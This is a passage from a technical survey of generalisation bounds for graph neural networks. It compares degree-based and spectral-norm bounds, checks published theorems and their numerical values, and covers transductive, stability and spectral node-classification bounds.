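- C depends on the depth. When all the Lipschitz constants are 1, it contains L³/2. Together with the sum over layers, the bound grows like L^(5/2), although the paper suggests that it grows linearly. When the constants exceed 1, C grows exponentially with L.
- ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the feature matrix. On the star with all features equal to 1, ‖X‖ · ‖P‖ = 10 · 1, no better than the degree-based limit of 10.
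- The paper computes no constant for the last term, and its proof includes the square of the width there. The theorem therefore gives no number for a particular training set.

### Four architectures compared

The next table follows the paper's comparison of how the bounds depend on the graph. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) has a classifier after every convolution, and the paper averages the classifiers' losses. GraphSAGE with mean aggregation replaces a node's features with the average of its neighbours' features, so its diffusion matrix, labelled A_mean in the table, is A with each row divided by the node's degree. The last column gives the newest bound's factor for the 100-node star at L = 4.

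| Network | Garg and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* | Star, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | D^(L−1) | D^((L−1)/2) | 1 | 1 |
| MPGNN | D^(L−1) | D^(L−1) | ‖A‖^(L−1) | 985 |
| GIN | none | none | average of ‖A‖, …, ‖A‖^(L−1) | 365 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | none | none | ‖A_mean‖^(L−1) | 985 |

The spectral norm is the wrong measure for GraphSAGE. An average of feature vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so the method of Liao and colleagues, which tracks the largest feature norm at any node, gives a factor of 1 on every graph. On the star, the spectral norm of A_mean is 9.95, because each of the 99 leaves copies the hub's features. A hub with large features therefore raises the root mean square of the feature norms, even though none of them exceeds the original maximum.

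Raising the norm to a power exaggerates this further. On the star, A_mean² has norm 1, because after two steps the hub returns to its own value and each leaf receives the average of the leaves. The norm of A_mean³ is only 9.95. For a symmetric matrix, the norm of a power equals the power of the norm, but A_mean is not symmetric.

### What the lower bound on complete graphs proves

Theorem 3.2 of *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* gives a lower bound of the order of

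‖P‖^(L−1) · Π_i s_i / √m

for the gap between expected and training loss, with probability at least 0.1 and for large m. The example uses a complete graph with self-loops and the unnormalised matrix P, whose entries are all 1, so ‖P‖ = N. The network has no nonlinearities, and the loss is logistic.

Every example has the same graph and features, and a fair coin decides its label. The network therefore outputs the same vector for every example. The features point in the direction that the product of the weight matrices stretches most, so the length α of this vector is N^(L−1) times the product's largest singular value, which can be as large as Π_i s_i.

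The training loss differs from the expected loss only because the two labels rarely occur equally often. The share of one label typically deviates from ½ by about 1/(2√m). For suitable weights, the losses for the two labels differ by order α, so the gap between training and expected loss is of order α/√m. With 100 nodes and three convolutions, mixing increases this gap by a factor of a million.

This proves that a bound on the logistic loss must allow for the growth of the outputs under repeated mixing. It does not apply to the classification error, because a constant prediction is wrong half the time and its training error differs from ½ by about 1/(2√m), however large α is. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out margin bounds with a weaker dependence on the graph. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues for ordinary networks has a similar limitation.

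The example also does not show that the spectral norm is a better measure than the degree. In a complete graph with self-loops, D and ‖P‖ both equal N, so the lower bound is equally consistent with a factor of D^(L−1). For the normalised matrix, ‖P‖ = 1 and the lower bound contains no graph factor.

The paper describes its upper and lower bounds as matching, but they match only if we treat the loss limit M as a constant. In the example, the logistic loss can reach the order of α, so the upper bound grows like α^(3/2) instead of α. With 100 nodes, three convolutions and spectral norms of 1, the bounds can differ by a factor of up to about 1,000, before counting widths and ranks.

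### Yi's topology-aware bounds

A bound that uses only ‖P‖ = 1 treats all graphs alike. Liang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their bound for adversarial attacks, because it cannot distinguish harmful changes to the edges from harmless ones. In April 2026, Yi proposed a factor that depends on more of the graph's structure.

Without the ReLUs, the scores of a GCN would be

(1/N) · 1ᵀ P^(L−1) X W_1 · … · W_L,

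where 1 is the vector of N ones. The vector 1ᵀP^(L−1) lists the total weight with which each node's input features reach the readout. Yi's Theorem 1 therefore measures the graph by

q = ‖P^(L−1) 1‖² / N,

and bounds the error on new graphs by the training margin error at γ plus

O( √( (B² L² K q · Π_i ‖W_i‖² · Σ_i (‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) + ln(Lm/δ)) / (γ² m) ) ).

Since q is at most ‖P‖^(2(L−1)), the graph factor is never larger than in Sun and Lin's bound. On the star with the normalised matrix, q is 0.81 for one convolution and 0.77 for two. As the depth increases, q on a connected graph approaches (Σ√d_i)²/(N · Σd_i), which is 0.755 for the star. The complexity term contains √q, so the reduction on the star is at most 13%.

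There is no reduction if all nodes have the same degree, because then P1 = 1 and q = 1. Like D, q has to cover every permitted graph, so it equals 1 if even one possible input is a ring or complete graph. Most of the improvement Yi reports comes from replacing h ln(Lh) with the number of classes K. That replacement remains unproved, as explained for ordinary networks.

Theorem 2 replaces Kq with h and uses the eigenvalues λ of P. It multiplies each ratio ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖² by the square of a sensitivity g_i, which is computed with a filter ψ, a function that must satisfy |ψ(λ)| ≥ |λ| at every eigenvalue. Setting ψ(λ) = λ gives the smallest bound, with g_i = 1 for the normalised matrix.

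Yi recommends other filters as diagnostic tools, even though they make the bound larger. One of them is

ψ(λ) = (1 + 2ξ)/(1 + ξ(1 − λ)), with ξ > 0,

which emphasises features that vary slowly across the graph. If g_i for this filter grew with depth relative to its value for ψ(λ) = λ, that would indicate over-smoothing, the tendency of deep graph networks to make all nodes' features alike. But for the normalised matrix this can never happen. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the maxima that define g_i are attained there, so the ratio is 1 + 2ξ for every graph and every convolution. It depends only on the chosen ξ.

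### The Taylor step and the missing ReLU masks

Both theorems start from a first-order Taylor expansion of the scores in the weights and drop the remainder. Yi uses the same step to derive a new perturbation lemma, Lemma 7, without the factor e or the condition ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L. This lemma is false even for a network with two weights on a graph with one node. If the input and both weights are 1 and each weight increases by t > 0, the output increases by (1 + t)² − 1 = 2t + t², but the lemma allows a change of at most 2t. Liang and colleagues go further and write the linear approximation as an exact equality.

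This error is easy to repair by restoring the usual condition and the factor e. With L weights equal to 1 and t = 1/L, the output changes by (1 + 1/L)^L − 1 < 1.72, whereas the linear approximation gives 1.

The treatment of the ReLU causes a more serious problem. The derivative of the scores contains a mask for every layer, a diagonal matrix with entry 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. Yi replaces all masks by the identity, arguing that they can only make the squared response smaller. However, a mask can also remove a term that would have cancelled another. Consider

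f(x) = v_1 · ReLU(x) + v_2 · ReLU(−x)

at x = 1. Increasing v_1 and v_2 by t raises the output by t, since only the first unit is active. Without the masks, the hidden values would be 1 and −1, and the predicted change would be zero.

If P has negative entries, the theorem's graph factor q can fail. For example, on two connected nodes, the matrix P with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) computes differences between neighbours. Since P1 = 0, q = 0 for any number of convolutions. If the nodes have features 1 and 0 and all weights are 1, the values after one convolution and the ReLU are 1 and 0, and the readout is ½. Increasing the readout weight by t changes the output by t/2, but q = 0 implies that changing the weights cannot affect the output.

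### A recursion for every node

When P has no negative entries, we can avoid both the Taylor expansion and the masks by tracking all the nodes' feature norms at once. Let n_k be the vector that lists the norm of each node's features after k convolutions. By the triangle inequality, and because the ReLU does not increase norms,

n_k ≤ ‖W_k‖ · P n_{k−1}

holds for every entry. All entries of n_0 are at most B, so n_{L−1} is at most B · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_{L−1}‖ · P^(L−1) 1. The length of the score vector is therefore at most

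B · c · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖, with c = 1ᵀ P^(L−1) 1 / N.

The number c is the average row sum of P^(L−1). In the star example it is 0.64, exactly the readout we computed.

The same method gives a perturbation lemma. Let U_k again be the change to W_k, with ‖U_k‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖/L, and let e_k list the norms of the changes in the nodes' features. Then

e_k ≤ (1 + 1/L) · ‖W_k‖ · P e_{k−1} + ‖U_k‖ · P n_{k−1}.

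Both terms are at most a multiple of P^k 1, so the recursion for the multiples is the one for ordinary networks. The scores change by at most

e · B · c · ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, c is at most √q, which is at most ‖P‖^(L−1). An average row sum is no larger than the largest one, so c is also at most the degree factor. The next table compares the four measures on the 100-node star.

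| Factor in the output bound | Normalised P, 1 convolution | Normalised P, 3 convolutions | Adjacency matrix, 1 convolution | Adjacency matrix, 3 convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the degree | 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 970,299 |
| ‖P‖^(L−1) | 1 | 1 | 9.95 | 985 |
| √q | 0.90 | 0.87 | 9.95 | 985 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.98 | 196 |

For the adjacency matrix, c is the average number of walks of L − 1 steps that start at a node. For one-step walks, this is the average degree, which is only 1.98 in the star because almost all nodes are leaves.

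A factor of 1 is correct for averaging networks, but the proof needs the entrywise recursion. Yi considers a version of GraphSAGE with self-loops and infers q = 1 from P1 = 1. The derivation involves the row vector 1ᵀP^(L−1), however, and P is not symmetric here, so the inference fails. On the star with one convolution, the squared length of this vector divided by N is about 25. The factor c is the same whether we multiply from the left or the right, and it equals 1 because every row of P sums to 1.

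Using the new lemma in the PAC-Bayes proof gives the bound of Liao and colleagues with c² in place of D^(L−1) and h ln(Lh) unchanged. As with D, c must hold for every permitted graph, and we can ensure this in the same way.

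## Computing the graph bounds and comparing them with measured gaps

We compute a graph bound from the same weight norms and margins as for an ordinary network, plus a few numbers that describe the graphs. Published values of these bounds for message-passing networks range from thousands to more than 10^23. A measure based on second derivatives is much closer to the measured gaps, but its value on a sample is not a proven bound on the gap.

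### Measuring the graphs, the features and the readout

We calculate the graph factor for each graph in the dataset and use the largest value. If a new graph exceeds that value, we apply the earlier remedy. Finding the maximum degree only requires counting, and the norm of the normalised diffusion matrix is always 1. For an adjacency matrix, the norm is the largest eigenvalue, which we can find by power iteration. Computing the average row sum c takes even less work, because we only multiply the vector of ones by P a total of L − 1 times and average the entries.

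Dividing each row of A + I by its sum gives a matrix whose norm can exceed 1. Yi shows that the norm is at most the square root of (largest degree + 1)/(smallest degree + 1), which is about 2.6 for a star with 14 nodes. We can avoid this factor with a mean readout, because c = 1 for this matrix.

Many social network datasets have no node features, so researchers use a one-hot encoding of each node's degree, a vector with a 1 in the position for that degree and zeros elsewhere. The largest feature norm B is then 1, or √2 if we append a constant 1 to account for biases. The spectral norm of the whole feature matrix can be much larger. For one-hot features, it is the square root of the number of nodes that share the most common degree. In a ring of 100 nodes, every node has degree 2, so the spectral norm is 10.

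The mean readout adds no further factor, but taking the maximum of each feature separately can add a factor of up to √N. For example, two nodes with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 1), which is √2 times as long as either.

### Values for message-passing networks

Liao and colleagues compared their Theorem 3.4 with the Rademacher bound of Garg and colleagues on ten datasets. Besides PROTEINS and COLLAB, they used IMDB-B and IMDB-M, whose graphs connect actors who appeared in the same film. The other six consist of random 100-node graphs. The networks had width 128 and Lipschitz constants of 1, and each experiment used three random initialisations.

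The paper lists natural logarithms of the bounds, which the table converts to ordinary numbers.

| Dataset | Largest degree | Theorem 3.4, L = 2 | Rademacher, L = 2 | Theorem 3.4, L = 4 | Rademacher, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 4,700 | 130,000 | 4.0 × 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| IMDB-M | 88 | 4.2 million | 17 million | 2.1 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^13 |
| IMDB-B | 135 | 5.1 million | 35 million | 6.7 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^13 |
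| COLLAB | 491 | 260 million | 1.7 billion | 3.2 × 10^17 | 6.6 × 10^17 |

All of these bounds are vacuous, and they grow quickly with depth because DC exceeded 1 on every dataset. The values for Theorem 3.4 should be nearly twice as large, because the experiment used a formula with the constant 42, while the proof gives about 81.

At L = 2 the degree does not affect the bound in Theorem 3.4, so it cannot explain the differences between the datasets. The node features z_v start at zero, so the messages in the only step are zero and the network ignores the edges. The constants, the width and the number of training graphs contribute a factor of about 79 for PROTEINS and 37 for COLLAB. The remaining factor, about 59 for PROTEINS and 7 million for COLLAB, must come from the weight norms, the feature norms and γ, whose value the paper does not state.

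Training may explain part of this difference. Liao and colleagues used batches of 20 graphs for COLLAB because of limited memory, and batches of 128 for the other datasets. Over 50 passes through the data, the COLLAB networks therefore took about 11,250 training steps and the PROTEINS networks about 400. Weight norms often keep growing during training, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that norm-based bounds were worse with small batches.

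At L = 4, the degree contributes a factor of about 492^2.5 ≈ 5 million to the bound for COLLAB, but removing it would still leave a bound of about 60 billion. A better measure of the graph would therefore not be enough to make the bound informative.

The labels of the random graphs are random and independent of the graphs, so every network has an error of ½ on new graphs and the generalisation gap cannot exceed ½. Theorem 3.4's bound on this gap is between 2.4 and 4.8 million at L = 2, and between 2 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^23 at L = 8.

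Liao and colleagues write that the advantage of their bound, Theorem 3.4, over the Rademacher bound generally grows with degree, and in most cases with depth. Their results for the four Erdős–Rényi datasets, in which each pair of nodes is connected with the same probability, support the claim about degree. At L = 2, the Rademacher bound is 7 times larger than Theorem 3.4 for a maximum degree of 25 and 39 times larger for 87. This trend comes from a degree factor in the Rademacher bound that is unnecessary for a network without messages. The real datasets do not follow the trend. At L = 2, the ratio is 29 for PROTEINS but only 7 for COLLAB, which has a higher maximum degree.

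The claim about depth does not match the numbers. The advantage shrinks with depth on all six random datasets and on three of the four real ones. At L = 8, the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.5. This fits the earlier observation that replacing T/s with β^(L+1) loosens Theorem 3.4 by a growing factor.

### Using the diffusion norm instead

*Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* compares its bound with these two on IMDB-B, IMDB-M and COLLAB, for GCNs and message-passing networks with L = 2, 4 and 6. The new bound is always the smallest in its plots. The paper attributes the improvement to replacing the maximum degree with the spectral norm of P.

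This is plausible for GCNs, because the graph factor falls to 1, but for message passing on COLLAB most of the improvement must come from other parts of the formula. Liao and colleagues list 80,727 edges for the densest graph, which has at most 492 nodes. Even if this number counts every edge twice and includes self-loops, the average degree is at least 163. ‖A‖ is never smaller than the average degree, so at L = 4 the new graph factor ‖A‖³ is at least 4.3 million, compared with about 5.4 million in Theorem 3.4.

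Three choices in the experiment also make the comparison less clear:

- The networks used ReLUs. As Sun and Lin point out, the new theorem does not cover them.
- The theorem needs a limit M on the loss for every possible example. The experiment used M = 5.4 because no loss in the training or test data exceeded it.
- The calculation of Theorem 3.4 used the spectral norm of the whole feature matrix instead of the largest norm of a node's features. With one-hot features, this can make the older bound up to √492 ≈ 22 times too large on COLLAB.

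The new bound also limits the expected loss, which can be as large as M, while the older ones limit an error rate. A bound of 2 would be vacuous for an error rate but not for a loss that can reach 5.4.

### A Hessian measure on the scale of the gaps

Stopping the proof in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* before it replaces the Hessian's trace by a product of norms gives Lemma 4.1. Its main term is, up to a factor of 1 + ε,

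Σ_i √( M · (largest trace for layer i) · s_i² r_i² / m ),

where s_i r_i is the limit on the Frobenius norm of W_i. We can estimate the trace of a Hessian H without writing out the matrix by averaging uᵀHu over random vectors u with entries ±1.

In the paper's plots, this measure is on the same scale as the observed gaps, while an earlier norm-based bound is orders of magnitude larger. Both the gaps and the measure grew less than linearly with depth. The measure improves on the earlier bound because it uses the Hessian, which describes how the loss changes under small changes to the trained weights, so it doesn't assume that every layer stretches its input by the maximum amount. The measure is also insensitive to some rescaling of the weights. If we multiply a ReLU layer by a and divide the next by a, the first layer's Hessian trace falls by a factor of a² and its squared Frobenius norm rises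 by the same factor, so their product is unchanged.

However, Lemma 4.1 requires the largest trace over all inputs that can occur. A sample may miss it, so the value measured on a sample does not carry the lemma's guarantee. If one graph in 10,000 has a trace 100 times larger than all the others, a sample of 1,000 graphs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the computed value is then ten times too small.

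The lemma also includes the last term of the paper's Theorem 3.1, whose constant is unknown. If that constant were just the square of the width, the term would be about 30 for COLLAB at width 128, before including the factor ln(1/δ). The measure is therefore better evidence about which property of the network matters than about how large its error on new graphs will be.

### Fine-tuning with noise

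If sensitivity to weight noise contributes to the gap, reducing that sensitivity during training should narrow it. The same paper tests this on five-layer networks of width 300, pretrained on other molecules. At each training step, the algorithm draws ten random weight perturbations and averages the gradients of the loss at the weights plus and minus each perturbation. Using both signs cancels the first-order effect of the noise, so the algorithm approximately minimises the loss plus a multiple of the Hessian's trace.

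The next table shows results on five molecular datasets, averaged over five random seeds. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Molecules | Early stopping | Best of the five alternatives | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDER | 1,427 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| ClinTox | 1,478 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
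| BACE | 1,513 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

Training with noise had the best average on every dataset, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. On BACE, its lead was about one standard deviation across seeds. The method also takes more compute, because each step needs 20 gradients instead of one.

These results support noise stability as a goal for training. They are more informative than a correlation because the experiment deliberately changed the sensitivity to noise, and on BACE both the trace and the gap between training and test loss fell. They do not test the theorem, because the algorithm reduces an average over the training graphs, whereas the theorem concerns the largest trace over all graphs. The training and test molecules also had different core structures, so the two sets followed different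 distributions.

One of the alternatives penalises the distance from the pretrained weights, the same distance that norm-based bounds use when those weights are the reference matrices. This method came second on four of the five datasets, so controlling that distance seems useful too, even though the resulting bounds are vacuous.

### A bound from quantum optimisation

Huynh (2026), in *Query-Efficient Quantum Approximate Optimization via Graph-Conditioned Trust Regions*, reports a much smaller value. A graph network predicts settings for a quantum algorithm that divides a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges between them as possible. The loss is a squared distance between the predicted distribution of settings and a target. According to the paper, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 7.1. The largest loss in training was about 8.1, so even this value gives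 little information, and Huynh describes the bound as loose.

The theorem adds the following terms to the training loss:

4B · (product of the spectral norms) · √(2L ln(2h)) / √m + 3M · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With B = 2.1, three layers of spectral norm 1.5, h = 64 and m = 240, the first term is 9.9. The paper's calculation uses a factor of 2 instead of 4 and gives 4.9. The second term is 2.1 for δ = 0.05 and M = 8.1, so the correct sum is about 12.0, larger than the largest loss in training.

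The choice of M is also a problem, because 8.1 is only the largest loss in the training data. The paper derives an upper limit of about 187 on all possible losses, and using that value for M raises the sum to about 59.

The theorem also assumes its estimate of the Rademacher complexity instead of deriving it for this network. The estimate has no factor for the graph or for the readout, which combines a mean with a maximum over the nodes. The network rescales each node's features to a fixed variance after every layer. This can greatly magnify small differences, so the product of the spectral norms does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

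The paper gets a more useful guarantee by using 80 validation graphs to adjust the size of the predicted region of settings. For a new graph from the same distribution, the adjusted region contains the target with at least 90% probability.

### Checking a reported graph bound

A simple test is to replace every graph with two separate copies of itself. With a mean readout, the scores stay the same, and so do D, ‖P‖, c and the largest node feature norm. If the reported bound grows, it depends on graph size in a way the proofs show is unnecessary. This can happen, for example, when the bound uses the spectral norm of the feature matrix, which grows by a factor of √2.

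It is also worth checking the following:

- **Depth:** does L include the readout, and how many steps pass messages that are not zero?
- **Graph factor:** does it match the diffusion matrix and the readout of the trained network?
- **Loss limit:** does it follow from the definition of the loss, or is it only the largest value in the data?
- **Assumptions:** does the theorem allow the network's activations and normalisation layers?
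- **Scale:** are the plotted values logarithms, and in which base?

A report should also show the measured gaps, since one bound can be smaller than another without tracking the gap any better. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) tests *transductive* bounds, which concern predictions for nodes of a known graph. It compares the rankings given by several bounds with the measured gaps for nine datasets and five architectures. The classical complexity measures mostly failed to track the gaps, while the paper's own bound, based on distances between distributions of features, tracked them closely.

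## Bounds for classifying the nodes of a single graph

Many graph problems involve one large graph whose nodes need labels. For example, Cora is a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers in seven classes. A typical task is to predict the classes of most papers from their text, their citations and the labels of 140 papers. In the graph-level bounds, m is the number of graphs, not nodes, so it would be 1 here.

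We cannot count labelled nodes instead, because a node's score depends on its neighbours' features. The covering proof swapped training examples with those of a second, hypothetical sample and replaced each swap by a random sign. Swapping a node between two graphs also changes its neighbours' inputs, and hence their losses. The swap then affects many terms of the sum, so a single random sign cannot represent it. Keriven and Viegas (2026) make this objection in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* and believe that Lv's 2021 node-level proof uses the step incorrectly.

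The test nodes are also usually present during training, without their labels, so it is unclear what "new data" means. Vasileiou and colleagues describe two definitions from the literature. One draws a graph, a node and a label together, while the other fixes the graph and draws only nodes and labels.

### The transductive setting

In the transductive setting, the graph, the features and the labels of all N nodes are fixed. We choose m nodes at random and reveal their labels. The bound limits the error on the other N − m nodes, and it must hold for most choices of the m nodes. The nodes may depend on each other in any way, because only the split is random.

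The guarantee does not cover papers added to Cora later, or labelled nodes that someone chose by another rule, such as the oldest papers.

El-Yaniv and Pechyony introduced a matching version of Rademacher complexity in 2009. Give each node a random sign σ_i that is +1 or −1 with probability p each, and 0 otherwise. The transductive Rademacher complexity of a class of score vectors f is

(1/m + 1/(N − m)) · average over σ of the maximum over f of Σ σ_i f_i,

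where the sum runs over all N nodes. Their bound uses p = m(N − m)/N². With this p, a class that can produce every pattern of signs has complexity 2.

For two classes and one score per node, with probability at least 1 − δ over the split, every network in the class satisfies

error on unlabelled nodes ≤ training margin error at γ + complexity/γ + 5.05 · N√(min(m, N − m)) / (m(N − m)) + 0.8 · √(N ln(1/δ) / (m(N − m))).

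For 140 randomly chosen labelled nodes in Cora and δ = 0.01, the last two terms add up to 0.60. With fewer than 48 labelled nodes, they exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for every network.

### Weight norms, graph norms and features

*Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2021) bounds this complexity for graph convolutional networks. All L layers are convolutions of the form H_k = φ(b_k + P H_{k−1} W_k), and there is no readout. As in Bartlett's bound from 1996, the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit add up to at most ω. The magnitudes of the biases in each layer add up to at most β.

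Two norms describe the graph. ‖P‖_∞ is the largest row sum of P, taken over absolute values. ‖PX‖_(2→∞) is the largest Euclidean length of a column of PX, which lists one feature for all nodes after a single mixing step. With d input features and an activation whose Lipschitz constant is 1, Theorem 1 states that

complexity ≤ 2β · N²/(m(N − m)) · Σ_k (2ω‖P‖_∞)^k + ω√(2/d) · (2ω‖P‖_∞)^L · ‖PX‖_(2→∞) · √(ln N),

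where k runs from 0 to L − 1. The bound still contains a product over the layers, but of weight sums instead of spectral norms, and every layer adds a factor for the graph.

The second term needs three corrections. The proof in the appendix includes a factor N/(m(N − m)) that the theorem omits, and without it more labels would not reduce the term. Only L − 1 layers contribute a factor 2ω‖P‖_∞. Finally, the proof takes a maximum over d features and their negatives, which gives √(2 ln(2d)) instead of √(2 ln N/d). The corrected term is

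N/(m(N − m)) · ω · (2ω‖P‖_∞)^(L−1) · ‖PX‖_(2→∞) · √(2 ln(2d)).

For Cora, which has 1,433 features, the last correction makes the term 38 times larger, but the omitted factor makes it 133 times smaller.

The first term comes from the biases and is much larger than necessary. Because N²/(m(N − m)) is never below 4, this term is at least 8 for every split if β = 1. The proof adds up the absolute values of the random signs, although positive and negative signs mostly cancel. Accounting for this cancellation reduces the factor in front of the sum from about 41β to 0.12β in the Cora example.

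The proof also handles the mixing step incompletely, because it uses the same feature value for all neighbours of a node. The result still holds for a symmetric P with no negative entries, since P/‖P‖_∞ is then an average of signed permutation matrices, and permuting or flipping random signs does not change their distribution. The result can fail when each node takes the average of its neighbours. On a star with 99 leaves, every leaf then takes the hub's value, so that value can be chosen to match the sum of 99 random signs instead of one sign. This can make its contribution at least about eight times as large, although ‖P‖_∞ = 1.

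### What the bound predicts

If we add self-loops without normalising, P is A + I and ‖P‖_∞ equals D. For the normalised matrix, ‖P‖_∞ is at most √(D/(d_min + 1)), where d_min is the smallest degree. Normalising reduces ‖P‖_∞ from 3 to 1 on a ring and from 100 to 7.01 on the 100-node star. The bound is therefore smaller with normalisation, especially in deep networks.

Esser and colleagues consider their degree dependence weaker than that of Liao and colleagues, but they quote Liao and colleagues' factor as D^L. As shown earlier, that factor is D^((L−1)/2), which is about the same as the worst case here.

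The bound grows exponentially with depth if 2ω‖P‖_∞ is above 1. Esser and colleagues suggest keeping ω on the order of 1/‖P‖_∞ to prevent this. However, if ω = 1/(2‖P‖_∞) and there are no biases, each layer at least halves the largest possible feature value. The margins shrink too, so complexity/γ still grows at least like 2^L. The factor 2 in 2ω‖P‖_∞ comes from the proof technique, and Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir avoided a similar factor for ordinary networks.

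The experiments compared only trends, because the values of the bound lie above 1. One set of experiments used random graphs of 500 nodes in two groups, with more edges within groups than between them. The features also divided the nodes into two groups, and the experiments varied how well the two divisions agreed. When the divisions agree, averaging over neighbours preserves the features, and ‖PX‖_(2→∞) is larger. The measured generalisation error also rose with agreement. Esser and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that disagreement may help prevent overfitting.

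On both the random graphs and Cora, the generalisation error rose clearly over the first three layers and then more slowly, so its growth with depth was not exponential. Mixing the input features back into every layer lowers the bound, and the measured errors followed the order that the bound predicts.

Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, call bounds of this kind loose because the bounds ignore how the network was trained. They add that the bounds cannot explain why many graph networks get much worse with depth, or why some do well only when neighbouring nodes tend to share a label. Ghoshdastidar is an author of both papers.

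### A stability bound for one layer

An older approach does take training into account. Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, study a one-layer network φ(PXθ), with weights θ, trained by SGD. They call training uniformly stable with constant s if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most 2s. For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

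expected loss − training loss ≤ 2s + (4ms + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

where both losses are averages over the randomness of SGD. No weight norms appear, because the argument follows one training algorithm instead of covering a class of networks.

To bound s, consider two training runs whose data differ in one example. At each step, SGD picks that example with probability 1/m, which pushes the weights of the two runs apart. Every later step can magnify the difference. If λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of P, η the step size and T the number of steps, then

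s ≤ (C · ηλ²/m) · Σ_t (1 + cηλ²)^(t−1),

where t runs from 1 to T, and the constants C and c depend on the loss and the activation. Verma and Zhang summarise this as λ^(2T)/m. T counts training steps, not layers.

Even for a normalised matrix, where λ = 1, the sum grows like (1 + cη)^T, although the summary suggests that the bound stops growing with T in this case. With ten steps, 140 training nodes and all constants equal to 1, the limit on s is 1,023/140 ≈ 7.3. The experiments used a step size of 1 and 100 passes through the data, one example at a time. The theorem therefore shows how the graph can affect stability, but it gives no useful numerical bound for such training.

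The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent. Each example is a node together with its neighbours, and these neighbourhoods overlap in a single graph. The activation must have a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes the ReLU. The use of λ also requires the features of a whole neighbourhood to have norm at most 1. Normalising each node separately, as the experiments did, does not guarantee this. In the earlier star example, the hub receives 7.01 although λ = 1.

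The experiments on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, agree with the qualitative prediction. The gap between training and test loss was much larger with A + I than with normalised matrices. The weights of two runs whose training sets differed in one example also moved much further apart with A + I. But the gaps levelled off during training, and Verma and Zhang acknowledge that their bound does not reflect this.

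### Spectral networks in the Fourier domain

*Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (Martirosyan, Malitesta and colleagues, 2026) returns to the transductive setting, so the random split again replaces the independence assumption. The networks it studies mix features using a learned polynomial p of the normalised adjacency matrix. The graph Fourier transform writes the features as combinations of that matrix's eigenvectors. In these coordinates, the polynomial only multiplies component i by p(λ_i), where λ_i is the corresponding eigenvalue.

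The proof uses Gaussian numbers instead of random signs, because rotating a vector of independent standard Gaussians does not change its distribution. The complexity is therefore the same in both coordinate systems.

Let the polynomial in layer l be Σ_k θ_k q_k, with learned coefficients θ_l and fixed basis polynomials q_k. Let v_i list the values of the q_k at λ_i, let V be the largest ‖v_i‖, and let E_i be the squared length of the input features' component i. For activations with Lipschitz constant 1, Theorem 3 states that

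Gaussian complexity ≤ (1/√N) · V^(L−1) · Π_l (‖W_l‖ · ‖θ_l‖) · (Σ_i ‖v_i‖² E_i)^(1/2).

The bound again contains the spectral norms of the weight matrices, this time without a correction factor. For an ordinary graph convolution, V is at most 1, whatever the degrees. The last factor is small when the basis polynomials are small at the frequencies where the features have most of their energy.

However, this theorem can give only vacuous bounds on an error rate. Its right side is an upper limit on the root mean square of the scores over all N nodes. If a share ε of the m training nodes have margins of at most γ, the others have scores above γ in absolute value, so this root mean square is at least γ√((1 − ε)m/N). Converting to transductive Rademacher complexity multiplies the bound by √(π/2) · N²/(m(N − m)), and dividing by γ then gives at least 1.25 · √(1 − ε). Adding the training margin error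 ε brings the error bound to at least 1 for every graph, network and split.

Theorem 4, which covers networks without nonlinearities, does not have this problem because it replaces 1/√N with 1/N and V^(L−1)‖v_i‖ with ‖v_i‖^L. In the Cora example with node features of norm 1, the complexity term at γ = 1 is about 0.49 if all other factors equal 1. Martirosyan and colleagues suggest that covering numbers and Dudley's integral could also tighten the nonlinear bound.

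The experiments used a penalty, based on the last factor of Theorem 3, that discourages filters from amplifying the input features. The model had a single linear graph layer, so the experiments did not test the bound's dependence on depth. With Chebyshev polynomials as the basis, the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points and reduced the average gap in loss on all four datasets, but only one of the accuracy gains was statistically significant. With plain powers λ^k as the basis, the gap on the Squirrel dataset fell from 4.21 to 0.89, but accuracy also fell by 1.1 percentage points, so a smaller gap did not always mean a better classifier.

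### Counting the edges

In *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that a network can overfit the graph as well as the labels. More edges make the features of neighbouring nodes more alike, which can make the training data easier to fit. The features may then depend on patterns that do not recur elsewhere.

The paper defines the expected error over a distribution of nodes, from which the labelled nodes are sampled. Its Rademacher bound includes the number of edges that the network effectively uses, along with the usual factors for the parameters. The paper also derives a penalty that limits this number, and reports that the penalty improved generalisation on benchmark datasets.

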